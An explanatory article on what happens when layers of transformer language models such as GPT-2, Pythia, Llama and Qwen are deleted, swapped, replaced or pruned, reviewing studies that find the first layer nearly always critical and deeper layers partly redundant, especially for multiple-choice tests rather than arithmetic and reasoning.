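# Why removing the first layers of a transformer breaks it, and what that shows about what those layers compute

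## How layers are removed or swapped, and how the damage is measured

A large language model such as GPT-2 or Llama is a transformer, a neural network that passes text through a stack of layers to predict the next word or word fragment. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. The layers within a model share the same design and differ only in their position and weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers can therefore remove a layer from a trained model, swap two layers, or replace one with a copy of another, and measure how much worse the predictions get. In most models tested, removing a middle layer makes the predictions only slightly worse, while removing the first layer ruins them. Researchers still disagree about why the first layer matters so much and what it computes.

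### The parts of a transformer

Before any layer runs, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries for GPT-2). The embedding, a lookup table, then gives each token a vector, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and thousands in large ones. At this stage the vector for "bank" is the same whether the sentence is about rivers or money. After the last layer, the unembedding converts the vector at each position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

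*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a transformer with no layers. Such a model can predict the next token only from the current one, so the most it can learn is which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack", and any further ability comes from the layers.

Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). For each token, attention computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then uses them to bring in a weighted mix of information from those positions. The MLP then transforms the vector at each position separately. A normalization step rescales the vector before each part. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls this "pre-norm" arrangement the most common one in large language models.

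For layer removal, the important detail is that neither part overwrites its input. Each adds its result to the vector already there. Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream, and at any depth it is just the embedding plus the sum of everything the layers so far have added. With x(l) for the stream that enters a layer, and F for all that the layer computes, normalization included:

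x(l+1) = x(l) + F(x(l))

The first layer is the one that takes the embedding itself, x(0), as its input, and many papers therefore number it layer 0.

Some newer designs do not use the plain sum. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) describes a transformer with several residual streams and a different update rule, in which the earlier layers cannot be removed without breaking the computation. The equation does apply to GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and the similar models used in the experiments.

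### Deletion, swap and replacement

To delete a layer is to set F to zero. The update becomes x(l+1) = x(l), and the next layer receives what the deleted layer would have received. (Papers also call this skipping or zero ablation; other kinds of ablation, such as mean ablation, put an average value in place of the output.) Nothing else in the model changes, and in the plain version of the experiment nobody retrains it. In a model with five layers, deletion and its relatives look like this:

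| Intervention | Layers that run, in order |
|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Deletion of layer 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| Swap of layers 3 and 4 | 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 |
| Replacement of layer 3 by a copy of layer 4 | 1, 2, 4, 4, 5 |
| Removal of the contiguous block from 2 to 4 | 1, 5 |
| Removal of attention from layer 3 | 1, 2, 3 (MLP only), 4, 5 |

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, compared deleting layers with swapping them at every depth of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. In a swap, both layers still run, but each receives an input unlike those it received in training. Replacing a layer with a copy of another is harsher, because the replaced layer's computation is lost and the other's happens twice.

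Garcia (2026) complains in *No Free Swap* that people who call two layers "equivalent" often conflate these two tests. Replacement tests whether one layer can substitute for another, while a swap tests whether their order matters. In every pair of layers that Garcia compared, the swap changed the output no more than the replacement did. Garcia also used each test to pick layers to delete. In Qwen3-8B, deleting the layers picked by the swap test did several times less damage than deleting those picked by the replacement test, but in Llama-3.1-8B the choice of test made no difference.

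Replacing layers can also do more damage than removing them. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) replaced the middle layers of Llama2-7B with copies of its centre layer, and the model did far worse than when they skipped those layers. Running the middle layers in reverse or random order did less harm than skipping them. This suggests that the middle layers do different things, and that keeping them all matters more than keeping them in order.

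Pruning studies, which aim for a smaller model that needs less compute, often remove a contiguous block of layers. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) feed the stream that would have entered the block directly into the layer after it. They then "heal" the model by retraining it briefly on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. The remaining layers can learn to compensate for the missing ones during healing, so a score measured afterward isn't directly comparable with a score from deletion alone.

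It is possible, finally, to remove half a layer. In GPT-2 and Llama the MLP runs after attention, on the stream that attention has already changed:

F(x) = Attention(x) + MLP(x + Attention(x))

When a model runs attention and the MLP in sequence, removing the attention also changes the MLP's input. Pythia runs the two in parallel, so that F(x) = Attention(x) + MLP(x), and removing one doesn't change the other's output in that layer. The same experiment therefore means slightly different things in different model families.

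### Measures of damage

The most common measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If deleting a layer changes only the last probability, from 1/8 to 1/1000, the product becomes 1/8000 and the perplexity rises fivefold to 20, even though the other two predictions are as good as before.

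Guessing uniformly at random over a vocabulary of 50,000 gives a perplexity of 50,000, and a broken model that confidently predicts the wrong tokens can do worse. Men and colleagues found much milder damage when they removed the last layer of Llama2-7B, which raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Removing only that layer's attention raised it to 7.65, and removing only its MLP raised it to 12.35, so nearly all the damage came from losing the MLP. Attention can matter much more at the start of the network. *First Attentions Last* (2025) reports that in two GPT-2 models, removing the first layer's attention raises perplexity far more than removing attention from later layers.

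Perplexity can also mislead about what a component is for. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) studies Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that combines ordinary attention with linear attention. Removing all the linear attention raised perplexity from 7.6 to 268,337, while removing all the ordinary attention raised it only to 625. But the ordinary attention was still important for performance on tasks.

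Perplexity compares a model's predictions with the text, while KL divergence compares the damaged model's predictions with the intact model's, so it registers any change, whether the predictions get better or worse. If p is the intact model's probability for a token and q is the damaged model's, the KL divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the vocabulary, and it is zero when the two models agree exactly. A coarser measure is top-prediction agreement, the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first. Lad and colleagues report both, which is useful because the two measures can disagree about which change is larger. With only two possible tokens, for example, if the intact model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the damaged model gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the top prediction changes but the KL divergence is only 0.08. If the probabilities instead go from 0.9 and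 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the top prediction stays the same but the KL divergence is 0.23.

Benchmarks are sets of questions with known answers. MMLU, a test of general knowledge and problem solving, offers four options per question, so a model that has lost all ability to answer them still scores about 25 per cent by guessing. Sun and colleagues therefore rescale each benchmark so that guessing counts as 0 and the intact model as 1. If the intact model scored 45 per cent on a four-option test and the altered model scored 35, the altered model's rescaled score would be 0.5, because it would have lost half its advantage over guessing.

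Accuracy and loss can respond differently to the removal of layers, so whether a layer is dispensable depends on the measure. When Gromov and colleagues removed more and more layers, healing the model each time, MMLU accuracy held steady and then dropped abruptly to chance, while the loss on ordinary text rose slowly and smoothly over the same range.

Block influence is a different sort of quantity, since it involves no deletion. Men and colleagues proposed it as a cheap way to guess which layers a model can spare, from how far each layer turns the stream while the model runs intact:

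block influence = 1 − average of [ x(l) · x(l+1) / ( |x(l)| × |x(l+1)| ) ]

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the layer's input and its output, and the average runs over tokens and texts. Say the stream enters as (3, 4) and the layer adds (1, −1), so that it leaves as (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5 and their dot product is 24. The cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, and the block influence is 0.04. (Gromov and colleagues use the same cosine but turn it into an angle and divide by π, which here gives about 0.09.)

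If the layer adds the same (1, −1) to a stream ten times as long, (30, 40), block influence falls to about 0.0004. In pre-norm models the stream tends to lengthen with depth, so a deep layer can have a low score even when it adds as much as an earlier layer. The score also ignores changes in length alone, so a layer that only doubled the stream's length would have a block influence of zero.

Men and colleagues found that deleting layers with higher block influence tends to raise perplexity more. But similarity between representations is only a proxy for how much a model needs a layer. On Qwen3-8B, Garcia tried another similarity score, CKA, to choose which layer to delete. Deleting the layer chosen using CKA, the eighth, raised perplexity by 9.6 per cent, while deleting the one chosen using the swap test, the eighteenth, raised it by 2.5 per cent.

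### Why a network might survive the loss of a layer

In older kinds of neural network, each layer's output replaces its input, so removing any layer breaks the only path through the network. In a residual network, each module adds its output to a running sum, much as a transformer's layers do. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) compares the two designs on image classification, using a 15-layer VGG network, which has no additive connections, and a 110-layer residual network grouped into 54 modules. Deleting any single layer of the VGG network reduced its performance to chance, but deleting a module from the residual network made no noticeable difference, except at the few modules that shrink the image, where the error rose modestly.

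Their explanation starts from writing the sum out in full. For two layers, F1 and F2:

x(2) = x(0) + F1(x(0)) + F2( x(0) + F1(x(0)) )

The input can take four paths to the output: it can skip both modules, or pass through F1 only, F2 only, or both. Each additional module doubles the number of paths, so 54 modules give 2^54. Deleting one module closes the half of the paths that run through it and leaves the other half open. The VGG network has only one path, so deleting any layer closes it.

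Short paths are the most likely to survive a deletion. When one module is deleted, a path through 5 of the 54 modules has a 91 per cent chance of surviving, and a path through 27 has a 50 per cent chance. Veit and colleagues measured how much of the gradient, the signal that adjusts weights in training, travels along paths of each length, and found that almost all of it came from paths of 5 to 17 modules. When they trained a network on a random 23 of the 54 modules at a time, which left only short paths, it did as well as the full network (5.96 per cent error against 6.10). Their formula for surviving paths also fits the damage from larger cuts. Performance dropped only slightly after ten deletions, which leave about a third of the five-module paths, but severely after twenty, which leave about 9 per cent. The error also rose smoothly as more modules were shuffled.

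This argument explains less about transformers than it seems to. F2 acts on the whole sum x(0) + F1(x(0)) and is not linear, so its output does not split into one piece per path. Removing F1 changes the input to F2 and every layer after it. Gromov and colleagues infer that deleting a layer from a language model should do little damage if the layer barely changes the residual stream, and more damage if the layer is early, because more layers then receive the changed input.

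Counting paths also doesn't distinguish between layers, because deleting any one of them closes half the paths. The count gives a reason to expect a residual network to survive the loss of a layer, but it doesn't explain why the first layer would be an exception. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) credits Veit and colleagues with finding that the first layer is exceptionally important in image networks too, but Veit's 2016 paper singles out only the modules that shrink the image.

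If a model collapses when a layer is deleted, the later layers must have depended on something that layer added. This could have been the product of a rich computation, or it could have been nearly the same vector for every token, a fixed offset to which training had tuned all the later weights. Perplexity might be just as bad in either case, so we can't tell from the collapse alone how complex the layer's computation was.

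## What happens when the first layers are removed or moved

The statement that a transformer's early layers matter most can mean that a model can't do without its first layer, that it can't do without its first few layers, or that only its middle layers are expendable. Experiments support the first claim in nearly every model tested, but they support the other two in only some models.

### Deleting the first layer

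An appendix to the 2023 Tuned Lens paper contains an early version of the experiment. Belrose and colleagues wanted to know whether a transformer refines its prediction in small steps, in which case removing one step should do little harm. They deleted one layer at a time from the 32-layer Pythia 6.9B and measured the loss on text from the Pile, a large public collection of documents. They found that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any of the other 31, including the second and the last, raised the loss by what they call a nearly imperceptible amount. They mentioned the first layer only briefly, as an exception they believed image networks share.

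In a 2024 paper revised in June 2025, Lad and colleagues deleted layers from more models: four sizes of GPT-2 (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters) and four of Pythia (410 million to 6.9 billion). They ran each altered model on a million tokens from the Pile. Overall, the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their top predictions without retraining. That range must exclude the first layer, because intervening there was catastrophic in all eight models.

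Lad and colleagues found that the models' predictions had very high entropy after the first layer was removed or moved. Entropy is the average of −ln p under the model's own probabilities, so it is near zero when a model puts almost all its probability on one token, and about 10.8 when it gives 50,000 tokens equal probability. The high entropy shows that the models were spreading probability over many tokens rather than confidently predicting a wrong one. But it doesn't show whether the output still depended on the text. A model that ignored the text and gave every token its overall frequency in English, at every position, would also have high entropy.

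Benchmark scores show whether a model has any ability left after losing its first layer. In a single-author preprint from May 2026, Garcia deleted the first layer of GPT-2 Medium (24 layers, 355 million parameters) and gave the model 200 questions from each of six benchmarks. On LAMBADA, where the model has to produce the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 49 per cent to zero. On HellaSwag, where it picks the best of four continuations, accuracy fell from 46.5 per cent to 29, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Deleting the sixth layer instead left LAMBADA at 44.5 per cent and HellaSwag unchanged. Two of the six scores hardly moved when the first layer was deleted, but the intact model was barely better than guessing on those tests.

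Larger models from other families show the same pattern. Sun and colleagues skipped each layer of Llama2-7B in turn and tested the model on an open version of LAMBADA. Skipping an early layer was catastrophic, while skipping a middle one did much less harm. Men and colleagues removed single layers from Llama2-7B and from Baichuan2-7B, a model trained mainly on Chinese, and found that the expendable layers in both were in the middle and later parts of the network.

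### Moving or copying the first layer

Deletion alone leaves open whether the model needs the first layer's output or needs that output to come first. Swapping the first two layers helps to separate these, since both still run. With F1 and F2 for what the two layers compute, the normal order and the swapped order give:

normal: x(2) = x(0) + F1(x(0)) + F2( x(0) + F1(x(0)) )

swapped: x(2) = x(0) + F2(x(0)) + F1( x(0) + F2(x(0)) )

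The two results are equal if neither layer's output depends on whether the other has already run.

That dependence is weak in the middle of the network. Lad and colleagues found that swapping two neighbouring middle layers does less harm than deleting one, which they take as a sign that some of the layers' operations commute. They also compared what layers write to the residual stream before and after a swap in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B, and found that the moved layers mostly kept writing much the same thing. Between the early layers and the midpoint, an MLP moved one place earlier tended to write something close to what the displaced layer had written there.

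In all eight GPT-2 and Pythia models, swapping the first two layers produced the same high-entropy output as removing the first layer, so the first layer has to run before the second. A likely reason is that, after the swap, the second layer receives the bare embedding, which is unlike its inputs in training, and the first layer then receives an unfamiliar input too. Swapping two middle layers changes their inputs less, probably because each layer adds little to a residual stream vector that is already large.

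Sun and colleagues also switched neighbouring layers in Llama2-7B and found the model fairly robust to this, except in the first and last few layers.

Garcia ran the harsher test, replacement, on all 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2 Medium, using 100 prompts of 128 tokens each. For each pair, he replaced each layer in turn with a copy of the other and recorded the larger of the two KL divergences from the intact model. The result was 2.60 for the first and second layers and below 0.10 for each of the other 22 pairs of neighbouring layers.

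A KL divergence of 2.60 means that the altered model gives the tokens the intact model expected about 13 times less probability, on a geometric average. At 0.10 the factor is about 1.1. Because Garcia reports only the worse direction, the figure doesn't show whether the damage came from losing the first layer or from running it twice. But the divergence is clearly larger for the first pair than for the others.

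Other results in the same preprint suggest that the first pair is less special in other models. BLOOM-560M has as many layers as GPT-2 Medium and vectors of the same length, but the divergence for its first pair was 25 times smaller. BLOOM encodes token positions differently, using a method called ALiBi, though the two models also differ in their training data and much else, and Garcia warns against attributing such gaps to position encoding.

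Llama-3.1-8B is the more striking exception. Garcia reports that swapping any two neighbouring layers in it, including the first two, changed the output by a KL divergence of less than 0.10. If correct, this contradicts the rule that a model can't survive a swap of its first two layers. But the test should be repeated before anyone builds on it, because it used only 100 prompts of 64 tokens, and the preprint gives two different counts (31 and 26) for how many of the 31 pairs fell below a stricter threshold of 0.05. The result also conflicts with what Sun's team saw in Llama2-7B, an earlier model of the same family.

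### The next few layers

In Pythia 6.9B, the second layer was as expendable as the twentieth, which contradicts the claim, common in summaries of this research, that "the first few layers" are critical. In other models, however, some layers after the first are also critical, and their position varies.

Comparing the residual stream at different depths is one way to look for a boundary between groups of layers. Sun and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between the outputs of every two layers in Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B. In the 13B model, which has 40 layers, they found four or five groups: the first layer alone, the second to fourth layers, the long middle, and the last one or two. Even layers far apart in the middle group had similar outputs. The opening group was shorter in the 7B model, which has 32 layers.

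Sun's team acknowledge that similar outputs don't prove layers are interchangeable. High similarity is weaker evidence that two layers share a representation than low similarity is that they don't. The grouping is more convincing because, in Llama2-7B, its boundaries match where skipping or switching layers starts to do serious damage.

Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, took a different approach. They treated the attention and the MLP of each layer as separate players in a team, with the model's accuracy on a benchmark as the team's score, and used the Shapley value to divide the credit. The Shapley value comes from game theory. It is the average amount that a player adds to the score, over all the teams that the player could join:

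Shapley value of i = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of players, S is any team without player i, and v is the score. If players join in random order, the factor in front is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i.

The method can detect contributions that plain deletion misses. Suppose a model has two parts that duplicate each other, and it scores 0.5 above guessing with either part or both. Deleting one part doesn't lower the score, so the deletion test gives each part a value of zero. But adding a part raises the score by 0.5 when the other is absent and by nothing when it is present. Averaging the two cases gives each part a value of 0.25, and these values add up to the full 0.5.

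The values can't practically be calculated exactly, because a 32-layer model has 64 players and therefore 2^64 possible teams. Zhang and colleagues removed at most four parts at once, and only neighbouring ones, which reduces the number of teams to about 250. This inflates the values, though they argue that it preserves their order. It also keeps the values close to the damage from ordinary deletion, averaged over models that may already lack a few neighbouring parts. In the imaginary model above, for example, the duplicates would get credit only if the sample included teams that lack both of them.

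They ran this on Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, using six benchmarks of reading comprehension, science questions and common sense. (Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has eight alternative MLPs and only some run for each token.) In each model, three parts near the input, which they named "cornerstone layers", received far more credit than the rest. They then checked this by deleting single parts.

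| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 80 | 32 |
| Cornerstones in the first layer | attention and MLP | attention and MLP | attention and experts |
| Third cornerstone | MLP of layer 2 | MLP of layer 4 | experts of layer 2 |
| Share of all credit held by the top three parts | 29.1% | 37.0% | 37.5% |
| Average drop in performance after deleting one cornerstone | 29.3% | 36.7% | 23.5% |
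| Average drop after deleting one other part | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

If all parts mattered equally, three of them would hold less than 5 per cent of the credit in the 32-layer models and less than 2 per cent in the 80-layer one. In the Llama models, deleting a single cornerstone usually reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. It took only half a layer to do that, for instance the first layer's attention with its MLP left in place. Mixtral was sturdier, and on five of the six benchmarks it stayed somewhat above guessing after losing a cornerstone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model which uses different experts for different tokens learns to rely less on any one of them, but they didn't test this. (One passage in their paper places Mixtral's third cornerstone in the fourth layer, but their own table and the values for individual benchmarks point to the second.)

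The third cornerstone matters most for the claim about the first few layers. In Llama 3 70B, the MLP of the fourth layer received more credit than any part of the first layer on all six benchmarks. In Llama 3 8B, the MLP of the second layer received the most credit on four of the six. The first layer is therefore not always the most important one. Importance also doesn't decline steadily from the input onward, since the 70B model's second and third layers contained no cornerstone.

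Garcia's preprint reports many pruning experiments that delete layers near the input in three models, often because a pruning method wrongly identified those layers as expendable. It gives the resulting rise in perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The tests differ slightly between models, so comparisons are safer within a model than between models.

| Model | Early layers deleted | Rise in perplexity | Later layers deleted | Rise in perplexity |
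|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (24 layers) | 4 | 5.3% | 6 | 5.1% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 3, 4 | 63.2% | 6, 16 | 11.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 3 | 24.1% | 26 | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3, 4, 6 | 489.5% | 11, 12, 26 | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | 2 | 23.0% | 18 | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2, 3 | 422.8% | 18, 22 | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2, 3, 4 | 111.8% | 16, 18, 21 | 10.2% |

The table somewhat understates the harm of removing layers from the middle of the network, because a pruning method had picked most of the later layers shown as the ones whose removal would do little damage. But removing three randomly chosen layers from the middle and later part of Llama-3.1-8B still reduced performance by only 40.4 per cent.

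Deleting one layer soon after the first does limited damage in all three models. In GPT-2 Medium it does no more damage than deleting a deeper layer. Garcia also found that deleting the second, eleventh and seventeenth layers of GPT-2 Medium together caused a rise of 13.1 per cent, and that deleting the third, sixteenth and twenty-first layers of Qwen3-8B caused a rise of 7.1 per cent. Among neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL, replacement did the least damage with the third and fourth, so they were closer substitutes for each other than any neighbouring pair in the middle.

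Deleting several early layers together can do much more damage than deleting one. In GPT-2 Medium, the third and fourth layers seemed the least important in the model when tested one at a time, but removing both raised perplexity twelve times as much as removing the fourth alone. The two layers may do overlapping work, so that either can compensate for the loss of the other. Or the later layers may be able to handle an input that is slightly wrong but not one that is very wrong. These perplexities are consistent with both explanations.

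One result in Qwen3-8B favours the second explanation, at least in part. Removing the second and third layers raised the model's perplexity to more than five times its normal value, but removing the fourth layer as well brought it down to about twice normal. If the damage came only from missing computation, removing another layer shouldn't help. It seems that the fourth layer raised perplexity further when it didn't receive its usual input.

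In Qwen3-8B, the seventh layer is also critical, though it is isolated from the other critical layers. Deleting it alone raised perplexity by 73.9 per cent, three times as much as deleting the second. In the replacement test, pairing the seventh layer with either neighbour gave KL divergences too extreme to compute in one direction. The only other neighbouring pair with this problem was the first and second layers. The seventh layer, about a fifth of the way through the model, is therefore critical in some of the same ways as the first, while most of the layers between them are not.

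Models differ in which layers they depend on heavily, so it is too broad to say that the first few layers are indispensable. Llama 3 8B depends heavily on its second layer, Llama 3 70B on its fourth, and Qwen3-8B on its seventh, while Pythia 6.9B can do without any single layer after the first. Differences in method explain some of this variation, since Zhang's team measured accuracy after removing half a layer and Belrose's team measured loss after removing a whole one. Those differences don't explain why, within one model and one test, removing one layer can do far more damage than removing its neighbours.

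### The last layer

The evidence that the last layer is also special comes mainly from Llama2-7B, where removing that layer raised perplexity from about 8 to 13. Men and colleagues measured this on 100 samples from PG19, a collection of old books. The result surprised them because they had argued mathematically that deeper layers should be more redundant.

They explain the exception by treating the last MLP as working with the unembedding to turn the final vector into a choice of token. No later layer can correct or replace its contribution. Nearly all the damage came from losing the MLP, which fits this explanation.

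A model with a perplexity of 13 still predicts text reasonably well, and many older models do no better when intact. On the same kind of test, removing one or two badly chosen early layers can do several times as much harm as removing late layers.

In other model families, the importance of the last layer varies considerably. Belrose and colleagues found that deleting it from Pythia 6.9B had no more noticeable an effect than deleting a middle layer. Lad and colleagues report that swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in some of their models, again with high entropy, while the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Since they ran this experiment only on GPT-2 and Pythia, the models that failed must be Pythia models. A Pythia model may therefore tolerate losing its last layer better than having that layer moved, whereas middle layers tolerate being moved better than being removed.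 But the evidence is mixed, because benchmark scores in the same paper generally fell steeply after interventions on the last layer as well as the first.

The credit that Zhang and colleagues assigned also varies from model to model. In Llama 3 8B, the last layer's MLP was among the four most valuable parts on two of the six benchmarks, which agrees with the finding from Llama2-7B. In Mixtral, the last layer's attention stood out instead. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, it received 28.2 per cent of all the credit, more than any part of the first layer. The idea that the last MLP works as an extension of the unembedding doesn't explain the Mixtral result.

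Garcia's preprint contradicts itself about the last layer of GPT-2 Medium. It states that every pair involving the first or last layer has a replacement divergence above 2.0, but it also counts the last layer and its neighbour among the 22 pairs below 0.10. The preprint therefore doesn't settle whether a copy of the second-to-last layer could replace the last one. The two statements are consistent about the first layer.

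## How far the redundancy of deeper layers holds

Deleting a single deep layer does little harm in most models. The stronger claim, that a model can do without many of its deep layers, rests mainly on two pruning studies from 2024. They removed between a fifth and a half of the layers, depending on the model, and found that the models could still answer multiple-choice questions. Pruned models have since done much worse in tests of arithmetic, code and other tasks.

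### How the two methods choose layers

ShortGPT, the pruning method of Men and colleagues, ranks layers by block influence. It runs the intact model on unlabelled text, in their case old books, and records the residual stream before and after every layer. From these records it computes one block influence score per layer, then deletes the lowest-scoring layers until the model is small enough. The deleted layers don't have to be adjacent, and the model isn't retrained.

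Gromov and colleagues score whole blocks of neighbouring layers instead. They define the distance across a block as the angle between the stream that enters it and the stream that leaves it, divided by π. They measure this at the last token of each text, because only that token's vector can depend on the whole text, and average it over many texts. After choosing how many layers to remove, they compare every block of that length, remove the one with the smallest average angle, and heal the model.

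The scores of individual layers don't determine the score of the block they form. If two layers each turn the stream by 10 degrees, together they might turn it by 20 degrees, a distance of 0.11, or the second might undo the first, for a distance of zero. Each layer's block influence score is the same in both cases.

Gromov and colleagues healed the pruned models with QLoRA, a memory-saving form of retraining that stores the model's own weights at low precision, keeps them fixed, and trains only small added matrices. In their seven models, the blocks with the smallest angles were mostly deep and ended before the last layer. This led them to try a simpler rule that needs no measurement and removes the layers just before the last one. In Llama-2-70B, accuracy under this rule fell quickly toward chance without healing. After healing, the rule did about as well as choosing the block by its angle.

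Healing is unlikely to have taught the models the facts they needed for the test. It used at most 328 million tokens, less than 0.02 per cent of the two trillion or more that Llama 2 was trained on. Gromov and colleagues conclude that healing mainly repairs the mismatch where the block was removed.

### How many layers can go

Men and colleagues removed layers containing about a quarter of the parameters from each of four models. Llama2-13B lost 10 of its 40 layers, and its accuracy on MMLU fell only slightly, from 55.0 per cent to 54.7 in their table of results, although their introduction gives the accuracy after removal as 52.2. Averaged over 13 benchmarks, the four models kept 85 to 92 per cent of their original scores.

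That average makes the pruned models look better than they are, because it counts points that a model would get by guessing. The intact Llama2-7B scored 33 per cent on a test with three possible answers and 50 per cent on one with two, which is no better than guessing, so pruning could hardly lower either score. The pruned Llama2-7B kept 93 per cent of the intact model's advantage over guessing on MMLU, but only 61 per cent on HellaSwag.

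Gromov and colleagues kept removing layers until accuracy collapsed. The approximate share of layers gone when MMLU accuracy dropped to chance varied a lot between model families:

| Models | Share of layers removed at the collapse |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B, 13B and 70B) | 45–55% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen (first generation) | 20% |

Healing delayed the collapse only slightly, and accuracy on BoolQ showed a similar pattern. The often repeated claim that half the layers are unnecessary is therefore a finding about Llama 2. Gromov and colleagues think the Qwen models collapsed early because some of their shallow blocks also had small angles, which probably led the method to choose the wrong blocks.

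### Measures that fall sooner

Even in these two studies, other measures got worse while MMLU held steady. When Men and colleagues removed 5 of the 32 layers from a compressed version of Llama2-7B, perplexity rose from 8.0 to 11.4, but MMLU accuracy stayed at 43.17 per cent. The largest drop was on XSum, a test of writing one-sentence summaries of news articles. Removing about a quarter of the parameters cut Llama2-7B's score from 19.4 to 0.7 and Baichuan2-7B's from 20.8 to almost zero. The two 13B models kept more than half of their scores.

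Gromov and colleagues found that loss rose smoothly as they removed more layers, with no flat stretch at the start, but only in healed models. Before healing, loss jumped at about the same point where MMLU accuracy fell sharply.

They also tested Llama-2-70B on HellaSwag and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that the model solves in writing. Both scores began to fall as soon as they removed any layers. This could have been because the deeper layers do the harder computation, or because small errors build up when a model writes many tokens before it answers. To separate these explanations, they had the model write out its reasoning before each MMLU answer, and accuracy again held steady over a wide range of pruning.

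This is weak evidence against the build-up of errors. The intact model scored only about 43 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 69 per cent when it answered directly, so the written reasoning wasn't helping it. Gromov and colleagues nevertheless concluded that deep layers matter for reasoning, and suggested that shallow layers store knowledge.

How redundant the deeper layers appear also depends on how researchers score the test. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, deleted one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested each altered model on MMLU. When they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, only deleting one of the earliest layers lowered accuracy substantially. When the model had to write its answer, deleting a middle or deep layer did too.

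The questions were the same each time, so the knowledge they require can't explain the difference. A model may still rank the right answer highest but fail to generate it in a usable form.

The same study compared retrieval with reasoning. When Llama-3.1-8B had to find the value for a given key, deleting one of its first few layers lowered accuracy by as much as 80 percentage points, while deleting a later one made almost no difference. On GSM8K, the reasoning test, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell sharply when Song and colleagues deleted certain much later layers, including the 24th and the last of its 36. The worst drops exceeded 50 points. The seventh layer was also critical, which agrees with Garcia's finding that removing it sharply raises this model's perplexity.

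But the comparison changes both the task and the scoring method, because Song and colleagues scored retrieval by probabilities and GSM8K by the model's written answers. Their results also don't fully support their abstract, which ties reasoning to the deeper layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the layers that mattered most for GSM8K were shallow and middle ones.

### Mathematics and code

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, looked for the layers that models depend on for mathematics. For both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, they used the base model and three versions trained further, one by instruction tuning, one by distillation from a stronger model and one by reinforcement learning. They deleted each layer in turn and tested the models on GSM8K and on MATH500, a harder set of problems.

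The critical layers were the 24th of 28 in Qwen and the 16th and 19th of 32 in Llama. Deleting them typically lowered accuracy by 60 to 80 per cent. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the largest drops were only 10 to 30 per cent. The critical layers were largely the same in all versions of a model, so the initial training probably determines where they are.

Nepal and colleagues also grouped the token vectors at each depth by similarity and compared the groups with those after the first layer. For mathematics, the groups changed most around the critical layers. They call this analysis exploratory because it relied on one long prompt per task.

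*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), by Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues from the same university group, examines what goes wrong in pruned models. These models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves, which is a common explanation for their failures, but the text stayed mostly fluent when layers near the critical ones were removed from Qwen and Llama. Deleting the 25th layer of Mistral-7B made the output much more repetitive without lowering the scores, because the model gave a valid answer first and rambled afterward.

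Arithmetic was a more direct cause. In one problem, a pruned model correctly multiplied a farmer's 4 chickens by 8 to get 32, but then multiplied 32 by 6 eggs a day and got 364 instead of 192. To test whether long answers were to blame, Shrestha and colleagues used 200 arithmetic problems with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked only the first token. Deleting layers near the middle of Llama still caused large drops in performance. Deleting Qwen's 24th layer also made it much worse at closing parentheses when it wrote code.

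To test how much performance retraining could restore, they then removed a quarter of the layers from several models and fine-tuned each one on answers its intact version had written. The pruned Llama recovered about 90 per cent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63 per cent on tasks where it had to write the solution.

Training all the weights of the pruned models directly on GSM8K problems didn't close the gap either. Llama's score rose from 0.9 to 51.5 per cent, against 79.3 for the intact model, and Qwen's rose from 2.1 to 65.2 per cent, against 89.4. Mistral's score reached 11.3 per cent, against 46.1.

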